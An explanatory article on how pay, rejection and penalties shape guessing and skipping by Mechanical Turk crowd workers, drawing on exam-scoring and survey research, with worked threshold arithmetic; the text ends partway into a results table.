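# How pay and penalties affect guessing by paid online crowd workers, and the quality of the combined answers

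## How paid crowd work is organised

In paid crowd work, a requester splits a large job into thousands of very small tasks, posts them online, and pays workers a few cents for each one. People do these tasks better than computers, or did when the practice began. Examples include deciding what a photograph shows, copying the total from a receipt, and filling in a questionnaire. Requesters rarely know who the workers are and cannot watch them work, so many buy several answers to the same question and combine them, a step researchers call aggregation.

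A worker who is unsure of an answer can guess or skip the question, either by leaving it blank or by picking an option such as "don't know". Which pays better depends on what the requester will and won't pay for, and on whether accuracy earns a bonus. A guess can improve the combined answer if the worker has some relevant knowledge, but it only adds noise if the worker never looked at the task. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tested many payment rules with this problem in mind, often on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which was the best-known crowd-work marketplace until it closed on 30 September 2026.

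### Mechanical Turk from 2005 to 2026

Amazon announced a public test version of Mechanical Turk on 2 November 2005, according to the News Blog of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing arm. The name refers to an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human master hidden inside. Amazon's documentation later claimed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) repeats this figure but cautions that it was not a recent count.

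On Mechanical Turk's home page, Amazon offered the service for labelling machine-learning training data, running surveys, moderating content and removing duplicate records. The Pew Research Center examined what requesters posted in December 2015 and found that 37% of the groups of tasks asked workers to record information from an image, often a sales receipt, and another 26% asked them to transcribe audio or video. Surveys and experiments made the platform famous among academics but were a small share of the tasks. SPSP's *Mechanical Turk Quadruples Survey Fees, MTurkgate Ensues* (2015) reported that Amazon had told requesters that year that tasks needing ten or more workers each, mostly surveys and market research, made up less than 0.3% of the total. That figure understates their share of the work, since a single survey task might go to hundreds of people.

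Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and announced the full closure on 25 August. Its notice gave no reason beyond "following an assessment". Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, reports that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the notice on their screens, and that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject finished work and pay bonuses, after which any undecided work would be approved automatically. The closure also meant that two AWS services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, could no longer send labelling and review jobs to Mechanical Turk workers.

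Amazon did not explain the closure of Mechanical Turk, but others have offered reasons. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser with the workers' advocacy group Turkopticon, told CNBC that Amazon had put fewer resources into the platform as rivals arrived. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) links the closure to AI systems that now do some of the simple tasks (workers had also begun using such systems to do their tasks). Robinson, in *Sunsetting the MTurk Toolkit*, blames a data-quality crisis that began in 2018 and ended with more fraud than he could screen out. His company, CloudResearch, sells a competing platform, so it has an interest in this explanation. His usage figures are harder to dismiss because they concern his own product. At its peak, thousands of researchers ran studies through CloudResearch's Mechanical Turk software each day,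 but by 2026 fewer than ten did.

That evidence suggests that most academic requesters had left well before the end. Robinson writes that almost all of his customers had moved to CloudResearch's newer tools. Amazon named no official successor, but companies that train AI models could turn to Scale AI, Mercor or Prolific. Some insurance and travel firms were still using Mechanical Turk for data work in August, according to Pawloski, and had five weeks to find a replacement.

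### One photograph, from posting to label

On Mechanical Turk, the unit of paid work was the Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. One HIT might ask a worker to label a photograph of a bird "owl", "falcon" or "parrot". In an example from AWS's *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*, a project to categorise 10,000 images becomes 10,000 separate HITs. Hundreds of workers take these up at the same time, and the requester decides how many workers should answer each one.

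The requester also set the price, for example five cents an answer, with three answers per photograph. According to Amazon's *Pricing* page, Amazon added a fee of 20%, with a minimum of one cent, so each answer cost the requester six cents, each photograph 18 cents and the whole set $1,800. The fee rose to 40% of the reward for HITs with ten or more workers, so nine answers to one photograph cost 54 cents and ten cost 70. The minimum fee also made the surcharge proportionally higher on very cheap questions. Slides by Alexander Sorokin that Georgia Tech reproduces, on work he and David Forsyth presented in 2008, illustrate the platform with the question "Is this a dog?", which paid one cent. Under the later minimum fee, Amazon would also have received one cent for each answer.

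A worker browsing the site saw a list of HITs, accepted one, and had a set time to finish it. According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, someone who opened the owl photograph and could not tell what it showed could return the HIT unfinished without affecting their rating. Workers were not paid for time spent on a HIT they returned.

Skipping lets a worker decline one question and still submit the rest of the HIT, whereas returning gives up the whole HIT. Workers could skip a question only if the requester's form allowed it. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) shows the Mechanical Turk version of an image-classification template, which offers "House", "Car", "Storefront" and "Unclear". Choosing "Unclear" is roughly a skip, but the requester cannot tell whether the photograph was bad or the worker did not know the answer. If a HIT had a single compulsory question and no such option, the worker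 had to answer it or give up the five cents.

Once the three answers were in, the requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject each worker's submission. Approval released the reward. If the requester did nothing, the submission was approved automatically after a delay the requester had chosen in advance. The requester could also choose to pay a bonus, which Amazon said usually went to workers who had done particularly good work. The reward for a HIT was a flat sum, so a requester who wanted to pay by the number of right answers had to use the bonus.

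Last came the label. Under majority voting, the simplest form of aggregation, the answer with the most votes wins. AWS's *Use the wisdom of crowds with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* gives the case of two workers who choose "owl" and one who chooses "falcon": the label is "owl", with two thirds of the vote behind it. The method counts every worker alike, which can mislead. If the two "owl" workers are each right 60% of the time and the "falcon" worker 80% of the time, and if the two birds were equally likely to begin with and the workers err independently, then the probability that the bird is an owl is

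(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.36,

and the outvoted worker is probably right. Requesters on the platforms that remain go through much the same routine. For its own service, CloudResearch suggests accepting a label on which three of three reviewers agree, keeping a two-to-one majority or sending it for another opinion, and checking the image and the instructions when all three differ.

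### Rejection and what it cost

Amazon gave requesters three different standards for refusing to pay. The worker FAQs allowed requesters to reject work if they believed that the answer was wrong or that the worker had not completed the HIT correctly or followed the instructions. In Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, the contract that both sides accepted, requesters promised not to reject work "without good cause". AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* set the narrowest standard, advising requesters to reject work only when a worker was clearly making no effort, and not to penalise someone who misread the task or was given unclear instructions.

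A careful worker who called a falcon an owl could have the work rejected under the FAQs but not under the advice. In practice the requester decided, because the contract also relieved Amazon of any duty to resolve disputes. A worker could write to the requester and ask for a rejection to be reversed, which was possible within 30 days of submission. In an article about the closure in the magazine In These Times, Pawloski recalls that requesters could refuse payment without repercussions, and Kauffman lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems that Turkopticon dealt with. Both were organisers who heard from workers with grievances, so their accounts show that such rejections happened but not how common they were.

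When a requester rejected a submission, the worker was not paid for that HIT. Rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of past submissions that requesters had accepted, which many requesters used to decide who could take their tasks. The University of Pittsburgh warns its researchers about this harm, and AWS observed that most workers protected their rating and avoided requesters they thought unfair.

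A requester could also block a worker from all of that requester's future HITs, but the only financial penalty available was to withhold the reward and the bonus. For the owl photograph, a worker could receive five cents and a bonus, five cents alone, or nothing, and no requester could take back money the worker had earned elsewhere. To charge for individual wrong answers, a requester had to promise a bonus first and then subtract from it. Amazon could suspend a worker's account, but requesters did not control this penalty and it was not a charge per answer. Without fines, if a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, guessing can hurt the worker only by raising the risk of a lower approval rate or a block.

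### Checking answers nobody has the key to

Requesters pay for labels because they do not know the right ones, so it is hard for them to reward accuracy. The usual solution is to include gold questions, whose answers the requester already knows, and mix them in with the others so that workers cannot pick them out. AWS's *Review Policy Use Cases* describes a HIT in which a worker screens 20 photographs, five of them gold questions, for inappropriate content. If the worker gets fewer than four of the five right, the HIT goes to another worker, up to three workers in all.

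Five photographs are a small sample for judging a worker, and the pass mark is four correct. On yes-or-no questions, someone clicking at random passes with a probability of 6/32, or about 19%. With three possible labels, the probability is 11/243, or under 5%. An honest worker who is right on 80% of photographs in general still fails the test 26% of the time.

The requester decided what happened after a failure. Under the 2014 version of the platform's programming interface, documented in AWS's *Assignment Review Policies*, a requester could have the system automatically reject work when the gold score was too low. A blank counted as a failure to match the key, so a worker who skipped a gold question because they were unsure scored no better than one who guessed wrong, and worse than one who guessed right.

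Requesters could also check workers against each other instead of using gold questions. AWS's *HIT Review Policies* gives an example with three workers and four questions about a garment. At least two workers agree on each of three questions, and the system ignores the fourth. One worker matches the majority every time, while the other two each disagree with it once and score 66%. The policy also let requesters automatically reject work that scored below a threshold they chose. With a threshold of 70%, two of the three workers would have lost their pay over one disagreement each, whether or not the majority was correct.

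### Three sources of wrong answers

Workers can give wrong labels because they are honestly uncertain. A worker may look carefully and still be unable to tell, or may know enough to do better than chance but not enough to be certain. In the AWS post on bird images, majority voting recovered the true label for 272 of 302 photographs, and a method that gave more weight to the more reliable workers recovered 273. The photographs that both methods got wrong were some of the hardest in the set, and workers often confused parrots, sparrows and canaries with one another. AWS was advertising its own product on a fairly easy set of images, but the pattern is what one would expect if much of the remaining error came from hard images and little from careless work.

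Low effort means that the worker could have found the answer but did not take the time. From outside, it can be hard to distinguish from difficulty. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers mark faces in photographs with up to 14 faces, and accuracy dropped markedly as the number of faces rose. Crowded photographs are more tiring to mark correctly, and a flat reward per image pays less per minute for them. The paper's proposed explanations include mental load and uneven experience among the workers.

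Spammers ignore the question and click at random or always choose the first option, just to collect the fee. Other workers commit outright fraud by running scripts or several accounts at once, both of which the Participation Agreement forbade. Answers from either group carry no information about the photograph, however many a requester collects.

A worker who is honestly unsure may only need permission to skip, while a hurried worker may need a reason to slow down and a spammer may need to be excluded from the task. But all three can label the same picture of an owl "falcon", and a requester who rejects every wrong label penalises them equally.

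## When it pays a worker to guess

A worker who cares only about money decides whether to guess or skip based on the pay for a right answer, a wrong answer and a skip, and on their confidence, which is the probability they assign to their answer being right.

### The answering threshold

Let a right answer earn *a*, a wrong one cost *b* and a skip earn *s*. A worker with confidence *p* who answers can expect

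*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*,

while a skip earns *s* for certain. Answering therefore pays when

*p* > (*s* + *b*) / (*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. A larger penalty or a larger payment for skipping raises it, and a larger reward for being right lowers it. Money that the worker gets in every case, such as a flat fee paid alongside a bonus, cancels out. *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966) used this kind of reasoning to derive answering strategies for six ways of scoring tests, decades before crowd work.

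If the requester pays a flat fee of five cents for any submission, right and wrong answers earn the same, however confident the worker is. Even a blind guess therefore earns more than returning the HIT, which pays nothing. If the form has an "Unclear" button that also earns five cents, the worker has no financial reason to prefer guessing or clicking the button, and will probably choose whichever is quicker.

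A bonus for each right answer does not deter guessing either. If wrong answers carry no penalty and skips earn nothing, the threshold is 0/*a*, or zero. Someone clicking at random among "owl", "falcon" and "parrot" still earns a third of the bonus on average. Students seem to understand this, since the response rate on exams that count only right answers is usually very close to 100%, according to *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study at a Portuguese medical school.

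Paying for skips raises the threshold to *s*/*a* if errors still carry no penalty. If a right answer earns ten cents and a skip earns four, the threshold is 40%. With three labels, a blind guess earns 3.3 cents on average, so a skip payment smaller than that would have no effect. A spammer can also collect the payment by skipping every question.

Rejection can leave a worker worse off than not answering. Suppose a HIT pays five cents and has one compulsory question, and returning it earns nothing. If the answer is wrong, it is rejected, and the worker loses the fee and may lose future work. If each rejection carries a 1% chance of missing $10 of work, the expected future loss is ten cents. Then *a* is 5, *b* is 10 and *s* is 0, so the threshold is 10/15, or 67%. (*b* excludes the lost fee because a worker who returns the HIT doesn't get it either.) A worker who is 60% sure should return the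 HIT, since answering would earn 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 cent on average.

The threshold for the same HIT rises with the future loss:

| Expected future loss from a rejection | Answering threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 cents | 0% |
| 2.5 cents | 33% |
| 5 cents | 50% |
| 10 cents | 67% |
| 20 cents | 80% |
| 45 cents | 90% |

A rejected five-cent HIT lowered a worker's approval rate as much as a rejected 50-cent one, so the threshold for guessing falls as pay rises. At 50 cents, it is only 10/60, or 17%. Fear of rejection should therefore deter guessing most on the lowest-paid tasks.

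These figures assume that the requester catches every error and never rejects a right answer. If the requester can check only one answer in four, a wrong answer earns the fee three times out of four, and its expected value is 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 10 = +1.25 cents. Guessing is then profitable on average even when the worker has no idea of the answer. It can lose the worker money on average only if the requester catches more than a third of wrong answers. Mistaken rejections make guessing less profitable. If the requester catches every error but also rejects one right answer in ten, a right answer is worth only 3.5 cents on average and the threshold rises to 74%.

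A requester can also accidentally remove the incentive to skip. If a blank counts as an error, as it did on gold questions under Mechanical Turk's automatic review, skipping carries the same penalty as a wrong answer and the threshold for guessing falls back to zero.

### Negative marking in exams

Examiners have long dealt with the same problem by subtracting marks for wrong answers, a practice known as formula scoring. The usual penalty on a question with *k* options is 1/(*k* − 1) of a mark. With one mark for a right answer and none for a blank, the threshold formula then gives 1/*k*, so a blind guess breaks even on average and any partial knowledge makes answering worthwhile.

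In *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, Frary (1988) describes a test-taker who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. Guessing among the remaining three should produce five right answers and ten wrong ones. With a third of a mark deducted for each wrong answer, the score is 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ marks more than leaving every question blank. Early exam instructions told people not to guess when unsure, which put those who obeyed at a disadvantage. Most later versions encourage people to guess if they can eliminate an option.

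Examiners can get the same threshold by giving 1/*k* of a mark for each blank and nothing for an error. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring rules, traces this method to 1951. For the five-cent bird photograph with three labels, the exam penalty would be equivalent to a future loss of 2.5 cents. The ten-cent loss in the worked example is four times as large, and it deters workers who know a good deal about the picture from answering.

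Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, argue against formula scoring. The probabilities a test-taker gives to *k* options must add up to one, so the likeliest option has a probability of at least 1/*k*, which is the threshold at which answering breaks even. Someone trying to maximise their expected score therefore never gains by leaving a question blank, and telling them not to guess is pointless at best. Other people misjudge their own uncertainty or have other aims, and Budescu and Bar-Hillel think it is very hard to write adequate instructions for them. They prefer to count only right answers, since everyone then has the same simple reason to answer every question. With Attali, they later described the use of penalties as a case of intelligent professionals adopting an inferior practice (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali, in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*).

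The argument for penalties is that random guessing makes scores partly a matter of luck. Frary cites a 1975 proof by Frederic Lord that formula scores estimate ability better if people would otherwise have guessed at random on the questions they leave blank. Penalties therefore make most sense on very hard or timed tests, where many people have no idea about many of the questions. In a model summarised by the Paris School of Economics, the best rule also depends on the length of the test. It discourages blanks on a long test but rewards them on a short one, because a few lucky guesses can badly distort the estimate of a weak candidate's ability.

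A requester is buying the answers, whereas an examiner only uses them to measure the person. The requester may therefore lose useful information when a worker who is 60% sure of a bird's species gives no answer.

### What people know about the questions they skip

Lord's result depends on people having no useful knowledge about the questions they skip, and the older studies in Frary's review disagree on whether this is true. Cross and Frary (1977) found that test-takers did better than chance when they had to answer questions they had left blank. Angoff and Schrader (1984) found no reason to believe this, but a 1986 reanalysis of their data found above-chance success in one phase of the study. *The progress test of medicine* reports that Dutch medical students also showed partial knowledge when they had to pick the most likely option on questions they had marked "don't know".

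Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, ran a larger experiment with 337 radiology residents in the Netherlands. Each resident answered about 100 true-or-false questions with a "don't know" option and a one-mark penalty for errors, then about 100 more with neither. The researchers randomly assigned which set of questions came with the penalty. When residents could choose "don't know", one group skipped 26% of the questions and the other 30%. Knowledge, as measured by the half without penalties, accounted for 27% of the variation in penalised scores, and the tendency to skip accounted for another 8%. Among residents with equal knowledge by this measure, each extra percentage point of questions skipped went with a score 0.39 points lower for men and 0.25 points lower for women.

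However, the group averages suggest that skipping did not cause such a large loss. Counting right answers minus wrong ones, residents who could skip scored 31.5% on one set of questions and 34.3% on the other, while residents who had to answer the same sets scored about 30.8% and 35.0%. On average, skipping made little difference, as if residents would have got half of the skipped questions right. Everyone took the compulsory half second, so tiredness may have hidden some partial knowledge. The half without penalties may also have measured knowledge too roughly, so some of the apparent loss from skipping may reflect a lack of knowledge among the residents who skipped most.

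Penalties also made the scores more consistent. Reliability, which measures how consistently the questions rank the same people, averaged 0.74 with penalties and 0.62 without. In nine of the ten groups that Ravesloot and colleagues compared, the test without penalties would have needed between 33 and 230 extra questions to be equally reliable. Part of this gain may be spurious, since consistently cautious people also get consistent scores.

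*The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that some people skip too much. Dutch medical schools had replaced a test that penalised wrong answers with an adaptive one that did not allow skipping, and the study compared the results of 5,914 students who had taken both. Among first-year students with equal scores on the old test, those who had skipped one standard deviation more did 0.47 standard deviations better on the new one, so the old score had apparently understated what cautious students knew. By the fifth year the difference was 0.22, perhaps because students had learned when to answer. The effect varied a lot between students, and the analysis also found a reverse effect in the fifth year. Earlier experiments described in *A little bias goes a long way* also found that people facing a penalty tended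 to leave too many questions blank.

Some test-takers seem to skip too many questions, but it is not clear that the average test-taker does. It is uncertain whether crowd workers behave the same way, since the students could not leave the test and were not paid per question.

### Risk aversion and loss aversion

The threshold formula assumes that a worker values an expected cent the same as a certain one. A risk-averse worker prefers the certain cent and so needs more confidence before answering. Espinosa and Gardeazabal show in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* that penalising errors and rewarding blanks lead to the same choices only if people are neutral towards risk, and they attribute the differences they found in real exams to risk aversion.

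Studies disagree about how much this distorts results. Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, conclude from a model that any penalty harms test-takers more than it should, especially those averse to risk or loss, and that the bias in scores grows with the penalty. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or miss?*, estimate from Turkish university entrance exams that women and high-ability candidates are more risk-averse than others, but that the effect on scores is small. They conclude that a higher penalty would make the exam more precise with little added gender bias. They had no record of answers to individual questions, so they inferred skipping from the pattern of total scores.

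Loss aversion, part of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, means that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, judging both from a reference point. The theory also holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If a worker on the five-cent HIT counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a typical figure from experiments, the ten-cent future loss feels like 22.5 cents. The confidence needed to make a guess worthwhile then rises from 67% to 82%.

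Whether a worker guesses depends heavily on the reference point from which they judge gains and losses. Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher (2002), in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, asked people how certain they would need to be to answer in various hypothetical tests, and found them more willing to guess when they saw themselves as facing losses. A worker who already thinks of the five cents as earned might therefore guess to keep it, where another would return the HIT.

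*Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (Geng, Li and Varshney, 2019) applies prospect theory to crowd work. In its model, workers answer or skip yes-or-no questions, some of them gold. The requester multiplies a starting sum by 1/*T* for each gold question the worker gets right, leaves it unchanged for a skip and cuts it to zero for any error. At *T* = ½, this is a double-or-nothing rule. A worker with an expected reward of *Z* gains *Z*/*T* − *Z* from a right answer and loses *Z* from a wrong one, so the ordinary threshold for answering is a confidence of *T*. The requester can choose this threshold if workers maximise expected earnings.

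For workers who follow prospect theory, the model predicts an answer only when confidence *t* satisfies

*t* / (1 − *t*) > (*βT* / (1 − *T*))^(*δ*/*α*).

Here *β* is the extra weight on losses, *δ* describes how quickly the effect of further gains or losses shrinks, and *α* describes how far people distort probabilities. If all three equal one, the threshold is again *T*. With the typical values that Geng and colleagues take from earlier experiments (*β* = 2.25, *δ* = 0.88 and *α* = 0.69), a requester who sets *T* at 60% gets an actual threshold of about 83%. The derivation in the paper's appendix leads to a slightly different formula, which gives 84%.

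That gap would greatly change how many questions workers answer. In one of the paper's simulations, each worker's confidence varies evenly between 50% and an upper limit somewhere from 70% to 90%. Workers with a threshold of 60% would answer about 65% of the questions, while those with a threshold of 83% or 84% would answer only 2% to 4%. Real people are probably more willing to answer. The radiology residents answered more than 70% of their questions, though they faced a milder penalty.

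Geng and colleagues tested the model only in simulations. They assume that people know their own confidence and treat their current expected reward as money already in hand, so that an error feels like a loss. If workers instead measured their pay from zero, they would see only gains, because the variable part of the pay can never go negative, and so loss aversion would not affect their decision. The model also covers spammers, whose random guesses on a yes-or-no question are right half the time. A spammer who maximises expected earnings should therefore skip every question when *T* is above 50%. With typical loss aversion, the formula implies that a spammer would skip every question once *T* was above 31%, although the paper prints the inequality for this result the wrong way round.

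### Misjudged confidence and the cost of time

Workers can only compare the threshold with how confident they feel, and that confidence may be wrong. Suppose an overconfident worker is 75% sure of the falcon but is right only 60% of the time on photographs like it. On the five-cent HIT with a ten-cent future loss, this worker answers, expecting to earn 1.25 cents, but loses one cent on average. An underconfident worker who is 60% sure but right 75% of the time returns the HIT and forgoes an average gain of 1.25 cents. The requester therefore gets a label only from the less reliable worker.

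No penalty can correct for this, because the threshold applies to what people believe. Frary describes a related problem, misinformation. Test-takers who wrongly rule out the correct option and then guess among the rest, as the instructions advise, are certain to lose marks, so they score lower than those too timid to guess. Surveys have also found that some people believe random guessing lowers their score on average, although under the standard penalty it has no average effect.

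The simple formula also omits time. If answering takes longer than skipping, and the worker values the extra time at *c* cents, the threshold becomes (*s* + *b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b*). On the five-cent HIT, one cent's worth of time raises the threshold from 67% to 73%. Test-takers make a similar calculation. *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) reports that people who have not found a solution after a reasonably long time usually guess or leave the question blank. Frary adds that penalties can slow people down, as some agonise over whether they know enough to guess. Crowd workers are not paid for the time they spend deliberating.

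But a worker can also become more confident by spending more time on a question. Suppose a worker who glances at the photograph is 60% likely to be right, and one who looks carefully is 85% likely to be right but spends time worth 1.5 cents. If the requester pays five cents for any answer, the worker earns five cents by glancing and a net 3.5 cents by looking carefully. If the requester pays only for right answers, glancing still earns slightly more on average, 3 cents against 2.75. If each error also brings the ten-cent future loss, looking carefully becomes the best choice, with an average gain of 1.25 cents, while returning the HIT earns nothing and glancing loses one cent on average.

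In general, looking carefully pays better than answering at a glance when the gain in accuracy multiplied by (*a* + *b*) exceeds the cost of the extra time. A penalty can therefore lead workers to put in more effort as well as to skip more, but only if the extra effort costs little enough. If the careful look cost three cents, the worker would lose a quarter of a cent on average by taking it and would do better to return the HIT.

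## Rejection, reputation and the "don't know" answer

The ten-cent future loss in the worked examples is invented. On Mechanical Turk, the real loss depended largely on how far a worker's approval rate was above the minimum that requesters demanded, commonly 95%. Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010), in *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, note that rejections especially hurt access to better-paid work, and that workers could not see how often a requester rejected people.

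### The arithmetic of an approval rate

If a worker has 100 approved HITs and no rejections, the sixth rejection brings their approval rate below 95%, since 100/106 is 94.3%. A worker with 10,000 approvals can have 526 rejections and still be above 95%. A worker needs 19 approvals to offset each rejection if the requirement is 95%, and 49 if it is 98%.

A requester could also reject dozens of HITs at once. Suppose a worker with 500 approvals completes 50 quick HITs for a requester who rejects them all. The worker's approval rate drops from 100% to 90.9%, and getting back to 95% takes 450 more approvals, all from requesters who accept lower rates. In Turkopticon's *Turkers demands to Mturk*, workers accepted that some people deserved rejection but asked for a limit on how many rejections could count against anyone's rate.

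The expected loss from a wrong answer therefore varied from worker to worker. A veteran far above every cut-off would lose little beyond the fee from one more rejection, while a newcomer near a cut-off could also lose access to many of the better tasks. If workers had weighed these losses, newcomers would have needed to be much more confident than veterans before guessing.

### How workers tried to avoid rejection

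In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) studied what workers wrote about rejection. They had asked 391 workers in the United States to discuss the platform's Participation Agreement, and 437 of the 1,092 comments dealt with rejection. That share partly reflects the questions, because 303 of the 437 came from two discussion topics explicitly about rejected work.

The workers mostly agreed that careless or dishonest work deserved rejection, but they complained about rejections that accuracy could not have prevented. One worker had lost HITs because pressing the enter key submitted them early, and another failed a survey for skipping a translation section that the survey did not contain. This risk applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it gives workers a reason to avoid the HIT but no reason to choose "don't know" over a guess.

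McInnis and colleagues describe many workers who avoided unfamiliar requesters, preferred short tasks with clear standards and abandoned HITs that were taking too long. Others put their effort into whatever they thought the requester would check. One worker used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum, which protects the fee but doesn't necessarily improve the answer.

Irani and Silberman (2013), in *Turkopticon*, asked workers what they would put in a "Workers' Bill of Rights". Of the 67 who replied, 35 said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. The question invites grievances, so the figure is a poor guide to how often unfair rejection happened. The interviews with requesters are more informative. The head of one crowdsourcing company, which judged work automatically, said that his team might revise its algorithm after many complaints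 but would rarely reverse past decisions.

A bad reputation also hurt requesters. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) reports that requesters with good reputations attracted work of the same quality at twice the rate of those with bad ones. In the same project, a worker earned 40% more by working only for well-regarded requesters. Workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high but uncertain pay, which fits the risk aversion seen in exams.

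### A threat to reject wrong answers

Complaints show that workers feared rejection, but not what the fear did to their answers. Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012), in *Crowd IQ*, tested this directly. They took 36 questions from a standard intelligence test, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern from eight options, and posted each as its own HIT. Both versions of the task paid ten cents for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. One promised not to reject wrong answers, and the other warned that it would. (In the end the researchers accepted everything.)

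Without the threat, a blind guess earned 1.25 cents on average and risked nothing. The combined answers scored the equivalent of an IQ of 119, which about one person in ten exceeds. With the threat, the score was 138, which about one in 200 exceeds, and the work took nearly 50% longer, at just over nine hours.

That is a large effect for a change of wording, but it has several possible causes. Workers may have tried harder, or spammers may have gone elsewhere. Workers could also return a hard question, leaving it for someone who found it easier. This wouldn't help a survey researcher who needs an answer from each particular person. Kosinski and colleagues also didn't assign workers to the two versions at random. They ran the versions on different dates, matched by weekday and time of day, so some of the difference may come from who was online.

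### The 95% line as a quality filter

Requesters screened workers by approval rate because it seemed to work. Kosinski and colleagues compared five bands of workers and found that those with high rates gave much better answers. Differences between the bands below 95% were not statistically significant, and the researchers advised requesters not to use workers in those bands. Psychologists who tested the 95% cutoff on 694 workers found that 2.6% of those above it failed at least one attention check, against 33.9% of those below. They tried to repeat the comparison with a lower band of under 90%, but only 30 such workers responded in ten days, while more than 500 highly rated workers had responded in under two days. Workers with low ratings were evidently scarce or had stopped looking for tasks.

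An approval rate can only separate good workers from bad if requesters reject bad work, and many academics didn't. Xia (2022), in *Tragedy of the Commons*, interviewed 15 scholars who used crowd platforms. Most did not want to spend time arguing with workers about quality, and some approved everyone, including people they knew to be cheating, which made the ratings less useful to other researchers. One scholar had stopped relying on high ratings and deliberately recruited beginners, who he thought would try harder and would not yet recognise the usual attention checks.

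*A panel for lemons?* (2019), which drew on five studies with 1,875 workers, also warns that leniency in judging work can make the reputation system less informative. By 2022, Hauser, Moss and colleagues, in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, cited observations that a 95% requirement no longer protected data quality. Several of them worked for CloudResearch, which offered its own vetted pool of workers as the remedy, but their explanation fits what Xia heard. If requesters rarely reject work, almost every worker meets the requirement, and those who guess run little risk.

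### What Prolific allows

Prolific, a platform used heavily by academics, has kept rejection but restricts the grounds for it. According to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, researchers may reject people who fail attention checks, clearly make little effort, finish exceptionally fast, or skip crucial questions marked as compulsory. In studies of five minutes or more, participants must fail more than one attention check to be rejected on that ground. Poor accuracy is not a valid reason, so researchers can leave inaccurate answers out of the analysis but must still pay for them.

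This rule makes guessing much less risky for someone unsure of an answer. A wrong answer to a knowledge question earns the same fee as a right one, while skipping a compulsory question can lead to rejection. Choosing "don't know" from a list is also safe, since it counts as a response. Researchers cannot easily get round the rule by calling a hard question an attention check, because Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* permits only nonsensical questions and explicit instructions to respond in a certain way.

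Some limits on rejection are stricter than they look. To reject someone for speed, a researcher must show that their completion time was at least three standard deviations below the mean. If a study takes ten minutes on average with a standard deviation of four minutes, the cut-off is minus two minutes, so the researcher can't reject anyone for speed.

A rejection on Prolific still affects later work. Prolific uses acceptance rate, among other data, to decide who gets priority for studies, according to its *Submissions guide*, and too many rejections lead to removal from the platform. But Prolific caps the number of rejections in each study and makes researchers enter them one at a time, according to *How do I reject or return a submission?*, so losing 50 HITs in a single batch is much less likely. Participants can also dispute a rejection with Prolific's support staff, according to *Why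 was my submission rejected?*, whereas Amazon left disputes to the requester.

### Do people hide knowledge behind "don't know"?

How much information a requester loses when cautious workers answer "don't know" depends on what those workers actually know. Political scientists have argued about this for decades, because they use factual survey questions to measure how much citizens know about politics. Jeffery Mondak argued that "don't know" conceals partial knowledge, and that some people are more willing to guess than others. If so, a survey that counts right answers partly measures willingness to guess. He recommended that surveys discourage "don't know" answers.

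In a randomised experiment with live interviewers, published in 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock found no evidence that Americans who said "don't know" were hiding knowledge. Later work mostly supports this finding. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, cite several studies in which "don't know" mainly reflected a lack of information, including one that found no important role for personality. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, found that across 161 survey questions, the share of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half the variation in how confident the others felt about their answers.

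Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated the Luskin and Bullock experiment on three online platforms: the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES, an academic survey), Google Surveys and Mechanical Turk. Respondents received randomly assigned instructions that encouraged them either to guess or to say "don't know", then answered five political knowledge questions. The sample was 2,613 people, or 2,521 in the regressions that adjust for demographics.

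The table below shows the effects of encouraging guesses, calculated from the regressions in Brown and Pope's *Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*. The column for wrong answers is calculated from the effects on right and "don't know" answers, assuming there were no other kinds of response. The last column assumes that a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being right.

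| Platform | Change in "don't know" | Change in right answers | Change in wrong answers | Right answers expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
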